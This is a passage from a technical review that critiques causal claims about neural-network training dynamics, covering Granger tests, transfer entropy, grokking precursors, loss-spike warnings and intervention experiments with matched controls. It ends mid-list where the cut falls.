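Xu does not give the lag orders, but they can be worked out from the formula that links F to the partial R². The 59 updates give 50 windows at W = 10, 40 at W = 20 and 30 at W = 30. With 40 windows, an F of 11.2 implies a partial R² of 24% with one lag, 40% with two and 53% with three. Xu reports 23.8%, so that test must have used one lag. Only one lag order fits the published numbers for each of the six tests.

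The reversal at W = 20 therefore comes from comparing a test with one lag to a test with four. The two partial R² values are almost the same, 23.8% with one lag and 24.8% with four. If the lag counts were swapped, the p-values would be about 0.11 for the 23.8% and 0.0015 for the 24.8%. The evidence still slightly favours the gap-to-loss direction, because four useless lags would remove more of the variance by chance than one would, but the difference is too small to count as a reversal.

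At W = 30 the lag orders are swapped, and the loss-to-gap link now has the smaller p-value, although the gap-to-loss link has the larger partial R². Anyone judging direction by p-values would have to conclude that it reversed between W = 10 and W = 20 and then reversed back by W = 30.

Xu doesn't explain why the lag orders differ. An information criterion might have selected them, but if Xu kept whichever lag order gave the smallest p-value, the results would look more significant than they are. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026), which ranks possible causes by combining several methods, takes the best of three lags for each unit and therefore uses the resulting p-value only to screen candidates.

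### Longer windows cover a different part of the run

If each value of the gap is assigned to the last step of its window, a longer window makes the first value come later, so the window length also determines which part of training the test covers. Xu does not state this assignment, but the results suggest it. At W = 10, Xu reports correlations up to about step 25,000, whereas the last window starts at step 23,600 and has its midpoint at 24,600. Xu also defines each window by its final update in a companion theory paper.

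| Window | Steps covered by the test | Values | Separate windows | Values whose window includes the switch of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15,800–25,600 | 50 | About 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 17,800–25,600 | 40 | About 3 | 20 |
| 30 | 19,800–25,600 | 30 | About 2 | 20 |

The windows overlap, so the 40 values at W = 20 contain only about three windows' worth of separate data. A few lags cannot fully account for dependence that lasts 20 checkpoints, but the F-test counts the values as if they did.

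The switch of training data is probably the bigger problem. The model trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text, up to step 17,600. By the next checkpoint, at step 17,800, it had moved to another collection, OpenWebText, with a constant learning rate instead of a declining one. The validation loss dropped from 3.291 to 3.162 between those two checkpoints, which is 40 to 70 times the average change per checkpoint in the periods before and after. A drop that sudden may partly reflect a change in the text used to measure the loss.

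The gap changed most sharply at step 18,000, one checkpoint after the loss did. With two lags, the difference between the last two losses is very large at that point and small everywhere else, so it helps the full model fit the change in the gap. If the gap fell by about ten times its usual forecast error at that one checkpoint, this alone would give an F of about 54. Xu's strongest result could therefore come from a single event that affected the loss slightly earlier than the gap. Xu also found that the loss led by one checkpoint in seven of eight parameter groups, from the embedding to the late attention layers. This would be expected if the same event dominated all of them.

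The switch could also explain why the gap seems to become a better predictor at W = 20. The earlier updates contain no sign that the training text is about to change, so at W = 10 a forecast of the loss should miss the drop whether or not it uses the gap. That one large error makes any other improvement hard to see. At W = 20, the record starts at step 17,800, after the drop, so the forecasts avoid this error. To separate the effect of the switch from a real effect of the window length, all three tests would have to be run on the steps they share, from 19,800 onwards, with the same lag order.

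### The shift in lagged correlations

Xu based the expected reversal on correlations between the loss and the singular-value ratios at different lags, after subtracting a cubic curve from each series. In GPT-2, the loss led σ₃/σ₄ by one checkpoint at W = 10. Neither the loss nor σ₁/σ₂ led at W = 20, and σ₁/σ₂ led by two checkpoints at W = 30. σ₁/σ₂ also shows a shift in the same direction on its own, because it lagged the loss by two checkpoints at W = 10.

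This shift could easily come from the change in which steps the analysis covers, because the relationship varied so much during training. Over stretches of seven checkpoints, Xu found correlations between the gap and the loss of about −0.95 before the switch, 0.70 to 0.90 during the rapid improvement after it, and −0.53 to −0.78 once the model began to overfit. Timestamps do not seem to explain the shift, since stamping each window at its end would delay the ratio more as the window got longer.

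Xu saw a similar shift, without a switch of data, in a 51-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories.

| Window | Strongest correlation of σ₂/σ₃ with the loss | Lead of σ₂/σ₃, in checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.738 | −1 |
| 15 | −0.089 | −2 |
| 20 | −0.547 | +1 |
| 25 | −0.150 | +4 |

The correlations at W = 15 and W = 25 are too weak to show a lead or a lag, so the evidence for the shift comes from the other two rows. The W = 10 row matches the results for one of the four seeds. The loss led in all four at that window length, but the correlation was as low as 0.185 in one. Longer windows also remove the early part of these runs. When each window is stamped at its end, the first value comes at step 2,000 for W = 10 and step 4,000 for W = 20, while 70–80% of the improvement in validation loss happened between about steps 1,000 and 5,000.

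A more consistent finding is that σ₂/σ₃ rose, levelled off and then collapsed at about step 7,500 in all four seeds. When Xu defined the phases by whether the ratio was rising or falling, its average correlation with the loss during the collapse was 0.937. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because the method selects a stretch where the ratio falls steadily, and any loss that was also falling steadily would correlate strongly with it. Xu reports Granger tests only for the single GPT-2 run, although the four TinyStories runs would have allowed some replication.

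### Testing the gap with other metrics

Xu checked whether the gap only repeats information in the loss by using a regression to remove the part of the gap that the loss could explain. The remainder still Granger-caused the loss, with p-values between 0.007 and 0.027. Xu concludes that the gap captures something about the geometry of training that the loss does not.

This test adds little to the original one. A Granger test already includes the previous loss, so subtracting a multiple of that loss from the gap changes one coefficient and leaves the forecast the same. Only the older losses that Xu removed make a difference. At W = 20, the gap's partial R² was 23.8% in the ordinary test, 19.1% after removing the loss with one lag, and 13.8% with two. Part of the gap's apparent contribution therefore seems to come from older losses that the one-lag model left out.

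Xu also combined the gap with other summaries of the updates. At W = 10, the gap and k₉₅, an effective rank that measures how many directions the updates used, had a joint partial R² of 89.5%. With five metrics it was 94.6%. These are shares of the error left by the restricted model, and most of that error probably came from the switch. If the 46 ordinary forecast errors were each about 0.005, roughly twice the typical change in loss per checkpoint, they would contribute about 0.001 to the sum of squares. The drop of 0.129 would contribute about 0.017, or more than 90% of the total.

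A model that removes 95% of that error must be fitting the drop, but metrics computed before the switch cannot have predicted it. Most likely, some combination of the many lagged values happened to be unusual just beforehand. The model would then appear to forecast very accurately on the fitted data but would fail on another run.

The five-metric test at W = 20 has a partial R² of 95.4%, which is consistent with three lags. With that many lags, the full model estimates 19 coefficients from 37 rows. Even if the rows were independent, fifteen useless lagged values would explain about 45% of the remaining variance by chance. The published result is well above that, but the rows come from only about three separate windows. Xu did not test any of these models on held-out data.

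Xu warns that about 50 checkpoints give the tests limited power, that readers should treat the p-values cautiously, and that at this scale the gap has no practical advantage over measuring the validation loss. Xu still presents the reversal as a finding in the conclusion, but the evidence doesn't support it. The evidence does support that the gap changed within 200 to 400 steps of the switch, and that its relationship with the loss differed between phases of the run. The one-lag result at W = 20 is a reasonable hypothesis to test on new runs.

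### Repeating the test across seeds

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) ran Granger tests on 15 seeds of a small network learning addition modulo 97. They wanted to know whether grokking happens because the network's weight matrices become simpler. They measured simplicity by effective rank, which equals k for a matrix that uses k directions equally and no others.

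They logged test accuracy and the effective rank of the first layer every 500 steps for 100,000 steps. They then differenced both series and used AIC to choose the number of lags, up to four. Because the differences were not stationary in every seed, they repeated the test after further differencing.

| Series | Accuracy to rank: mean F | Significant seeds | Rank to accuracy: mean F | Significant seeds |
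|---|---|---|---|---|
| First differences | 24.8 | 15 of 15 | 2.8 | 6 of 15 |
| Differenced until stationary | 19.8 | 15 of 15 | 2.4 | 4 of 15 |

The result is much more consistent than one from a single run. But six of the 15 results in the weaker direction are significant, and chance would produce only about one. There may be some feedback, or the test may give too many false positives on these data. Test accuracy changes in a short burst and then stays at 100% for most of the run, so a few rows largely determine the estimates.

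It is also unclear whether the tests tell us much about the main fall in rank. Four lags cover only 2,000 steps. Test accuracy reached 95% at about step 12,600, and rank began to fall about 6,400 steps after that and fell fastest about 9,700 steps after it. By then accuracy had been flat for thousands of steps, so its recent changes could not help forecast rank. The strong link must therefore come mainly from small movements in effective rank around the time accuracy rose. Average rank went only from 115.7 to 115.9 between steps 10,000 and 12,500, but eventually fell to 104.

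Mehendale and Chopra acknowledge that the tests "largely restate the order of the two pulses". They have better evidence on timing from a small transformer. All 29 of its runs that grokked had memorised the training data by step 250, but test accuracy reached 95% anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The steepest fall in rank came about 900 steps after that on average, however late grokking occurred. These runs rule out a fixed delay between memorisation and the fall, which a Granger test on one run could not do.

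Whether simplification or grokking came first depends on how one defines each event. The fall in rank began about 1,900 steps before accuracy reached 95%, so simplification came first by that threshold, but in 28 of the 29 runs the fall began after accuracy had first reached 10%. Mehendale and Chopra base their conclusion that simplification does not cause grokking on experiments in which forcing the matrices to have low rank from the start did not make grokking happen earlier.

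### Causal pruning

Other work uses Granger's idea for pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing parameters. A common method removes those with values closest to zero. *A Granger-Causal Perspective on Gradient Descent with Application to Pruning* (Shah, Challa and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes removing parameters whose changes do not help to explain changes in the loss.

They started from an approximation for gradient descent. If the steps are small, the loss falls by about the sum of the squared parameter changes divided by the learning rate. In the earlier example with one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 moved the parameter from 3 to 2.4, so the approximation gives a fall of 0.6²/0.1, or 3.6. The actual fall was 3.24. Shah and colleagues replaced the single learning rate with a separate coefficient for each parameter:

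ΔL = γ₁(Δθ₁)² + γ₂(Δθ₂)² + …

They recorded the parameters and the loss after every step for a few epochs. They then fitted this equation to each layer with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They removed the parameters whose coefficients were zero and trained the remaining network further.

Shah and colleagues say they mean causality in Granger's sense, but their regression is not a Granger test. It relates the change in loss over one step to the parameter changes over the same step. The previous loss enters only because they subtract it to get that change, and they don't use earlier losses. They fit no restricted model that forecasts the loss from its own past, so they can't show that the parameters improve such a forecast.

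A parameter can matter even if Lasso sets its coefficient to zero. If two parameters always change by the same amount, Lasso can give one the whole coefficient and the other zero, even though both may matter to the network. Lasso also penalises large coefficients, so unless the analyst rescales the data, it tends to drop parameters that barely moved.

The experiments are more informative than the causal interpretation. Shah and colleagues pruned a 657,080-parameter version of LeNet, a small image-recognition network. When each method removed about 97.1% of the parameters, the network's accuracy was 68.11% with causal pruning and 46.8% with pruning by parameter size. The methods' choices differed for only 2.7% of the parameters. Removing weights is an intervention, so this is direct evidence that the choice of weights mattered in that network.

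The comparison does not show that the link with the loss explains causal pruning's advantage. Pruning the parameters that moved least, without using the loss, might work as well. Fitting the same regression after shuffling the changes in loss would be another useful control. The comparison also comes from a part of the curve where accuracy is very sensitive to the amount of pruning. For causal pruning, removing 98% of parameters instead of 96% caused a significant drop in accuracy, so the advantage could be quite different at other levels.

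Engineers have used transfer entropy in a similar way. *Transfer Entropy in Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) describes earlier work in which the same group used transfer entropy to adjust gradients, making training shorter and more stable. The paper also warns that transfer entropy is not an unequivocal indicator of causality. The improvement in training does not show that the method identified causes.

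### Transfer entropy and grokking

Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, make a claim about the direction of influence. They studied tensor networks, which represent a very large table of numbers as a chain of smaller ones. One model sorted low-resolution pictures of clothing into dresses, sneakers and bags, and another sorted satellite data into cropland, olive trees and grapevines.

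Each class has its own part of the model, called a mask. After every sweep (a pass of updates along the chain), the researchers recorded how strongly each mask responded to each input feature. They then calculated the transfer entropy between every feature in one mask and every feature in another, and averaged the results. The clothing model has 36 pixels, which gives 1,296 pairs in each direction.

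The average transfer entropy from the sneaker mask to the dress mask was higher than the corresponding value in the satellite model. Pomarico and colleagues call the difference statistically significant because the two averages were more than one standard deviation apart. They conclude that the sneaker mask "drives or conditions" the dress mask, and describe a causal hierarchy in which sneakers come first.

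That is a very weak standard. The largest z-score for the averages over all features was 1.52, which would correspond to a two-sided p-value of about 0.13 in an ordinary test. It rose to 2.78 with only the features that had the strongest responses. But these z-scores use the standard deviation of transfer entropy across pairs of features, rather than the uncertainty of the average, so neither is a proper test statistic. The paper also reports 60 z-scores for different directions and delays. At the shortest delay, the score was slightly higher from sneaker to bag (1.304) than from sneaker to dress (1.298).

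A higher value in the clothing model than in the satellite model shows that the two models trained differently, not that sneakers drive dresses. That claim would at least require comparing the two directions within the clothing model and checking both against the values that unrelated series with the same trends would give.

The timing of the masks could explain the difference without any influence between them. In the clothing model, the sneaker mask took shape a few sweeps before the dress mask, perhaps because sneakers were easier to recognise. In the satellite model, all three masks changed abruptly at about the same sweep. The masks are also parts of one model, which the training procedure rescales to a fixed total size after every update. Sneakers ended up with about 95% of the total weight, so their growth necessarily left less for the other classes.

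It is doubtful whether the clothing model grokked in the usual sense. Its overall training accuracy levelled off near 70%, so it never fitted its training set, and the improvement came after only about ten sweeps. Test accuracy reached about 90% for sneakers but was below 10% for bags. Training the same model without the sneaker pictures would test more directly whether learning to recognise dresses depends on them.

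## From a signal that comes first to an experiment on training

People who say that one training metric drives another may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the first metric changes before the second, that it forecasts which runs will change and when, or that changing it would change the outcome.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The signal comes first | Definitions of both events that do not depend on the result, and a comparison with other things that happen early |
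| The signal forecasts the outcome | Forecasts for new runs that beat a simple rule, with a count of false alarms |
| Changing the signal changes the outcome | An experiment that changes the signal, with a control that disturbs training equally in some other way |

A signal can come first in every run and still be useless for forecasting. The thermostat example showed that a quantity with a large effect can also be useless for forecasting.

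### A lead in every run

In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Achyuthan Sivasankar asked whether a network's hidden units, the intermediate quantities it computes, become organised before grokking. For each unit, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all inputs with the same answer, broke the resulting profile into frequencies and noted the strongest one. A network counted as synchronised once its units' agreement on one frequency scored at least 0.5 for 500 steps, on a scale where 0 is roughly chance and 1 is complete agreement.

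Memorisation came first in all 179 runs that grokked, and its average lead was longer than that of synchronisation. But within each of the nine tasks, every run had memorised its training set by the same checkpoint, so the time of memorisation could not indicate which run would grok sooner.

Synchronisation did only slightly better. Its timing had a pooled rank correlation of 0.18 with the timing of grokking, which accounts for about 3% of the variance in the ranks. For multiplication modulo 97, the standard deviation across seeds was 549 steps for the grokking step and 1,110 steps for the gap between synchronisation and grokking. Adding the average gap to the synchronisation step would therefore predict grokking less accurately than always guessing the average grokking step. The same was true in eight of the nine tasks.

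Even the order of events depends on how one reads the network. Finding frequencies requires listing the answers in some order. For multiplication modulo 7, the list could be in counting order (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6) or follow the successive powers of 3 (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5). The second list suits the task better because it turns multiplication into addition of positions. For multiplication modulo 97, with the answers listed by powers, synchronisation appeared before grokking in 17 of the 19 runs where it occurred. With the same activations read in counting order, it appeared first in only 1 of 11.

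Untrained networks already score higher with the powers, so that reading starts closer to any fixed cutoff. Sivasankar therefore also compared when each reading had risen by the same amount from its untrained level. The powers still came first in at least 16 of 20 runs for every prime.

### Why Sivasankar withdrew the earlier claims

In the first version of the paper, Sivasankar called synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking. The evidence was an experiment that changed weight decay after the network had synchronised. Such an experiment can show that weight decay affects the remaining delay before grokking, but it did not change synchronisation itself, so Sivasankar withdrew the causal claim.

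The first version also called synchronisation the earliest available predictor of the circuit that solves the task. That description is wrong because memorisation comes earlier and synchronisation predicts the time of grokking poorly.

The significance test had a more basic fault. It was supposed to compare the real score with scores from shuffled labels, but across the main run's checkpoints the shuffled scores had a standard deviation of at most 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. The test therefore had no random variation to use as a baseline. Sivasankar replaced the shuffled scores with scores from 200 untrained networks for each task, a demanding standard. For one task, 5% of untrained networks scored above 0.40, whereas the corresponding level for pure noise was 0.08.

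The precursor also appears early in multiplication when activations are grouped by product and the answers are listed as powers. The claim that it was specific to addition came from an analysis in which it appeared late in multiplication. That analysis averaged activations over inputs with the same sum, which is the wrong grouping for a network learning products.

In a smaller comparison, on permutations of five objects, the specialised reading was reported to precede grokking in six seeds and the ordinary frequency reading in none, but the ordinary reading had also preceded it in one of those seeds. Sivasankar reran the task with 20 seeds, and also stopped relying on several other analyses after a reader found inconsistencies, such as different synchronisation steps for the same run in different tables.

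The corrected version makes no causal claim. It is more useful than the original because it separates how early a signal appears from how much it reveals about a particular run.

### Rank as a precursor

For *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting and multiplication. For each task, Billa tracked the effective rank of the last layer's representations, which is roughly the number of directions they use. This rank fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. For hard tasks, the low point also came before learning in 100% of cases, where learning meant at least 50% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row.

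This result is almost inevitable because Billa classed tasks as easy or hard by when the networks learned them relative to the early changes in training. Addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication counted as hard because the networks learned them late. At the middle level of difficulty, the networks learned them between steps 2,600 and 6,900, long after the rank had reached its minimum. The learning-rate warm-up also ended before then, at step 1,000.

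Billa says that rank can indicate whether a capability is coming, but not when it will arrive relative to other tasks. However, the networks eventually learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and size, so a forecast of success every time would have been right for 142 of them. Billa stopped training one of the two exceptions early. The rank collapse also occurred for all eight tasks at all six sizes. To show that rank indicates whether a network will learn something, Billa would need many more tasks that networks fail to learn.

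A result from Pythia-2.8B, a public language model with 2.8 billion parameters, is harder to dismiss, although it comes from one task with 26 questions. On this logical deduction task, which was still hard for the model at the end of training, the change in rank came about 49,000 steps before the capability appeared. Billa's easier benchmarks for the same model showed no such gap.

### Warnings of loss spikes

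In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 and tried to predict loss spikes, defined as at least a tenfold rise above the recent median. A warning counted as correct if it came within the 500 updates before a spike. They chose the signals and thresholds on 16 runs and tested them on 16 others, which contained 23 spikes.

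One signal was an estimate of how many dimensions describe the recent path of the loss. Another was roughness, the size of the step-to-step changes in the logarithm of the loss relative to its overall variation. A low value of either signal was a warning.

| Signal | Spikes with a warning | False alarms per 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Roughness of the loss | 23 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Minimum loss | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |
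| Dimension estimate from the loss | 22 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Minimum gradient norm | 22 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Maximum size of an update | 15 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Maximum attention score | 4 of 23 | 1.70 |

Spikes were rare, so even at a rate of 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates, about half of the roughness rule's warnings were false. The published rates correspond to whole numbers of alarms if Karlov and Kravatskiy scored about 94,000 updates, which gives 23 false alarms. The rule still did far better than chance, because the 500-update stretches before the spikes would cover only about 12% of those updates.

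The forecasts also worked on new runs, although the false-alarm rate was slightly above the limit of 2 that Karlov and Kravatskiy had set when choosing the thresholds. The difference between 22 and 23 detections is too small to favour the simple measure over the elaborate one, but the simple one is easier to compute. All the runs learned the same task with similar settings, so the thresholds may not work for a large language model.

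None of this shows that low roughness causes spikes. Adding random noise to the logged loss would raise its roughness and could silence the alarm, but it wouldn't change the training run, so the spikes would still occur. AdamW may be a common driver of both low roughness and spikes. After a long stretch of very small gradients, its running average of squared gradients becomes very small. AdamW divides by the square root of this average, so an ordinary gradient can then produce an unusually large update.

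A developer could still use the alarm to decide when to save a checkpoint, since a false alarm would use only some extra storage. Lowering the learning rate at each alarm is riskier, because it might slow training without preventing the spike. It is also an intervention, so finding out whether it helps requires an experiment.

### Branching a run

Comparing an altered run with a separate ordinary run tests an intervention inefficiently, because even two ordinary runs can differ a great deal. A branch experiment continues training from one checkpoint at least twice, once unchanged and once with the intervention. The branches start from the same training state and can use the same batches, so later differences come from the intervention, apart from small numerical effects in the hardware.

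Comparing branches from the same checkpoint can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If the step at which grokking occurs has a standard deviation of 549 across runs, as it did for multiplication modulo 97, a researcher would need about 20 ordinary and 20 altered runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 500-step delay. If grokking times in branches from the same checkpoint had a correlation of 0.9, about five pairs of ordinary and altered branches would be enough.

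The pairs should come from different seeds. Many branches from one checkpoint show precisely how that checkpoint responds, but another checkpoint may respond differently, as one did in the earlier experiment with tripled weight decay.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, used branches to study why training accuracy pulls ahead of validation accuracy during fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network). They suspected that networks first learn features that many examples share, then fit details of individual examples. If so, the gradients of different examples should increasingly affect different parameters. Their measure of this, the dispersion, correlated positively with the accuracy gap in all 90 language runs, and in 89 after they removed a linear trend.

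The researchers built a dataset in which they controlled how much of each example was unique to it. They saved the model at the start and when training accuracy first reached 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%. From each saved point they ran four branches of 150 updates with the same model, optimiser and data. The intervention moved the size of each example's gradient towards the batch average, parameter by parameter, while keeping its sign. One branch left the gradients alone, and the other three moved their sizes 25%, 50% or 100% of the way to the average. They repeated this for 12 combinations of batch size and dataset.

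| Training accuracy at the branch point | Median change in the accuracy gap at full strength, in percentage points | Combinations where a stronger dose tended to shrink the gap more |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −0.53 | 6 of 12 |
| 50% | −3.65 | 7 of 12 |
| 75% | −7.30 | 9 of 12 |
| 87.5% | −11.79 | 11 of 12 |
| 93.75% | −4.91 | 10 of 12 |

Six of 12 is what we would expect by chance, so there is no sign of a consistent effect at the start. Later in training the effect is fairly clear. A researcher who had branched only at the start would probably have concluded that the intervention did nothing. The difference between early and late training fits Li and colleagues' explanation, but the gap to be reduced may also have been smaller early on.

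In a follow-up with five training runs, training accuracy fell by 5.44 points and validation accuracy by 0.99. The intervention mostly made the network fit its training data less well, so the smaller gap between the two accuracies was not a sign of better generalisation.

When Li and colleagues raised the share of each example that was unique to it from 30% to 70%, the final gap rose from 18.5 to 52.7 points. This is good evidence that features unique to single examples can produce a gap, although in this dataset they could not help with validation examples.

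### What a control has to match

An intervention can affect training just by disrupting it. A matched control disrupts training by a similar amount without making the change of interest, so the choice of control largely determines what the comparison shows.

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. A single direction accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance in the changes to their attention weights. Xu then repeated the training and, after step 500, removed part or all of the gradient outside 16 main directions of movement. With full removal, none of the 12 runs grokked.

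In the control, keeping 16 random directions instead also stopped grokking. The network has about 290,000 parameters, so restricting its gradient to any 16 directions is probably too severe. The full-strength experiment is therefore weak evidence about the particular directions Xu had found.

Removing 75% of the gradient outside the main directions delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, or 20% to 25%, whereas partial removal with random directions changed the timing by fewer than 50 steps. Xu concludes that grokking requires access to specific learned directions, but the intervention kept those directions and weakened all the others. If anything, the delay suggests that grokking also requires movement outside them.

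The random control was also much weaker than it appears. Sixteen random directions contain only about 0.006% of the squared length of a typical gradient with 290,000 entries, so removing 75% of the gradient outside them is almost the same as multiplying the whole gradient by 0.25. AdamW divides by a running average of the gradient's size, which largely cancels a constant rescaling, so the control was close to no intervention. A better control would keep 16 unrelated directions that contain as large a share of the gradient as the main directions do.

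### Capping the rank of a memory

Rank is easier to control than many metrics because a researcher can impose an exact limit. Larson (2026) did this in *When the Gradient Sees Rank*, using networks that store pairs of vectors, called keys and values, in one square matrix. To retrieve a value, the network multiplies the matrix by the corresponding key. Exact recall of K independent values from K independent keys requires a matrix of rank at least K, because a matrix of lower rank can't produce K independent outputs.

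Larson limited the rank at every training step and measured the share of answers with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the correct value. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. With four pairs, the share was at most 0.0004 when the rank limit was 3 or less, and 0.97 when it was 4.

The limit clearly matters, but the cutoff exaggerates how sudden the change is. If the values are at right angles to each other, the best average cosine that a matrix of rank K − 1 can achieve is

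√(1 − 1/K)

with every answer equally imperfect. For four pairs this is 0.866. Training rewards a high average cosine, so it favours a solution in which all four answers fall just short of 0.9 and count as failures. For eight pairs and a limit of 7, the formula gives 0.935, which is above the cutoff. Larson's one successful run of that kind, in a related task, had an average cosine of 0.930 on single-step queries, and 99.6% of its answers passed.

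Two other runs with that limit failed because the method that imposed it was numerically unstable. The main results have only one value for each setting, so Larson can't tell failures caused by low rank from failures caused by this instability. The algebra still gives a good reason to expect the effect, and the grokking experiments generally lack such a reason.

With larger matrices, the learned effective rank reached 91% to 97% of its target, but at most 65% of answers passed the cutoff, so a high rank was not sufficient. The experiment therefore supports rank as a limit on what this kind of memory can store. It doesn't show that raising the rank would make a network learn sooner, as Billa's precursor might lead people to hope.

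### Readable information that does not steer

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested whether information that can be read from a network also affects its answers. Xun trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read a target variable from the activations of Pythia language models of six sizes, at eight checkpoints each. The probe was almost perfect by step 1,000 at every size. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction and measured the change in how strongly the model favoured the right answer. As a control, Xun pushed the activations by the same amount in random directions.

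In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the push had no detectable effect. Four of the other five effects were in the wrong direction, all within the first 2,000 steps. Xun used a cutoff of two standard deviations, so 48 tests would produce about two such results by chance, only slightly fewer than the five observed.

The experiment was also too noisy to rule out small effects in the biggest models. The largest effect anywhere was 0.016 on the scale of the model's output scores. The noise level was 0.029 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 for the 12-billion-parameter model, so a true effect of 0.016 would be hard to detect in either.

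The relative strength of the same push changed during training. In the largest model, typical activity along the probe's direction was 0.038 at step 1,000 and 2.16 at the end of training. A push of size 1 was about 26 times the typical activity at step 1,000 and less than half of it by the end. Xun also tried other strengths and reports no clear response in the 43 combinations.

These results give good reason not to assume that a readable direction is useful for controlling a model. Xun's stronger claim, that representations become readable before they become causal, has less support. The probe already worked at the first checkpoint, so no steering effect could have been observed earlier, and steering never became reliably effective afterwards. Steering was also applied to saved checkpoints and did not alter training, so it tested how a model used a direction when answering, not how the growth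 of that direction affects later learning.

### One metric, several ways to change it

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, whether dispersion rose or fell depended on how they measured it. After the full-strength intervention, it was lower in 51 of 60 cases when they ignored the size of each example's gradient. When they included the size, it was higher in 56 of 60, typically about 24 times as high. Poorly fitted examples usually have larger gradients, which probably explains the increase.

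The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed a related problem in 2004 under the name "ambiguous manipulations". Total cholesterol, for example, includes LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have different relationships with heart disease. The effect of raising the total therefore depends on which part rises. Similarly, "increase the weight norm" could describe more than one experiment.

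In the earlier run with two parameters, for example, increasing the squared norm by 1 adds 0.125 to the loss at the next step if the whole increase is in θ₁, but only 0.045 if it is in θ₂. Ten steps after the change, the increase in θ₁ adds less than a millionth to the loss, while the increase in θ₂ still adds 0.018.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) provides an example from real training. Howe trained a small transformer on addition modulo 97 and added a second loss that pulled together its representations of certain inputs. In one version, these were inputs with the same sum, a + b, and the extra loss raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Howe then trained networks without the extra loss, rescaling their weights to follow the same path of norms.

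| Change to training | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 |
| Extra loss that groups inputs by a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Extra loss that groups inputs by a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Extra loss that groups inputs at random | 0 of 20 |
| Ordinary loss with the norm raised to follow the a + b runs | 0 of 15 |

Most runs with the first kind of extra loss generalised with a high norm, but none of the runs with a directly raised norm did. The norm alone therefore did not determine whether a run generalised, but it did have an effect. Holding it low made every seed generalise, at a median of 8.6 times the normal speed.

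Howe also argues that the correct grouping speeds up grokking, but this holds less generally than the title suggests. The typical run with the correct grouping was faster than its ordinary counterpart only at the highest of the three strengths tested, and slower at the other two. Eight of the 30 runs with the correct grouping did not generalise in the available time, while all the ordinary runs generalised. The contrast with random groups is much stronger evidence that the content of the extra loss matters.

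Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) also strengthened their evidence by controlling for the norm in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They measured how evenly a network's representations spread across directions. In all 10 runs, this evenness fell below a threshold before grokking, on average 1,020 steps earlier. That result is consistent with a true rate as low as about 69%.

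Truong and colleagues then prevented the fall in spread by mixing the representations, which delayed grokking by 5,020 steps (p = 0.044). When they also kept the weight norm on its normal path, the delay was 8,304 steps (p = 0.00005), so the norm is unlikely to explain the delay. But mixing could also blur information that the network needs, and the norm control doesn't rule that out. The same fall in spread occurred in a simpler type of network that never grokked, and they do not claim to have fully established causation.

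The effect of an intervention can also depend on the task. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, studied the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two updates depends on which mini-batch comes first. In the earlier arithmetic experiments, this defect had grown before grokking in all 12 runs, but it also grew 30- to 50-fold on tasks where grokking never occurred. Xu compared attempts to increase or suppress the defect on three kinds of task, including SCAN, which requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and Dyck, which requires tracking how deeply brackets are nested.

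| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large push along the defect's direction | No effect | Did not grok | About 50% faster |
| Noise at right angles to the gradient | No effect | Somewhat faster | About 40% faster |
| Removing the gradient outside the main directions | Did not grok | About 2.3 times slower | About 50% slower |

When Xu restricted movement outside the main directions, grokking was slower or absent in all three tasks, which supports the claim that this movement helps. Xu interprets the last row as evidence that the movement is always necessary, but the SCAN and Dyck networks still grokked under the restriction.

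Variation between seeds makes some of these effects hard to judge. Xu reports a speed-up of about 32% from noise on SCAN, compared with the fastest ordinary run. But the reported steps are about 8,500 with noise and 9,500 for that run, which differ by only 11%. The other ordinary runs took up to 17,500 steps. On the Dyck task, the restricted network grokked at about step 4,500 and the baseline at 2,900, but ordinary runs with two other seeds took 4,400 and 7,500 steps. Starting both versions from the same parameters helps, but Xu would need several such pairs to estimate the effect reliably.

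An experiment that tries to change a signal should also check that the signal changed. Pushing the parameters along the defect's direction moves them to a new point, where the defect could be higher, lower or the same. Without measuring it again, a researcher can't tell whether a null result means that the defect has no effect or that the push failed to change it.

### The order of the checks

Many of these problems show up in existing logs, so it makes sense to look there before paying for an experiment. A researcher with a promising signal could proceed as follows:

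1. Define the signal and the outcome, including thresholds, smoothing and timestamps, before looking at the test runs. See whether the order survives other reasonable definitions.
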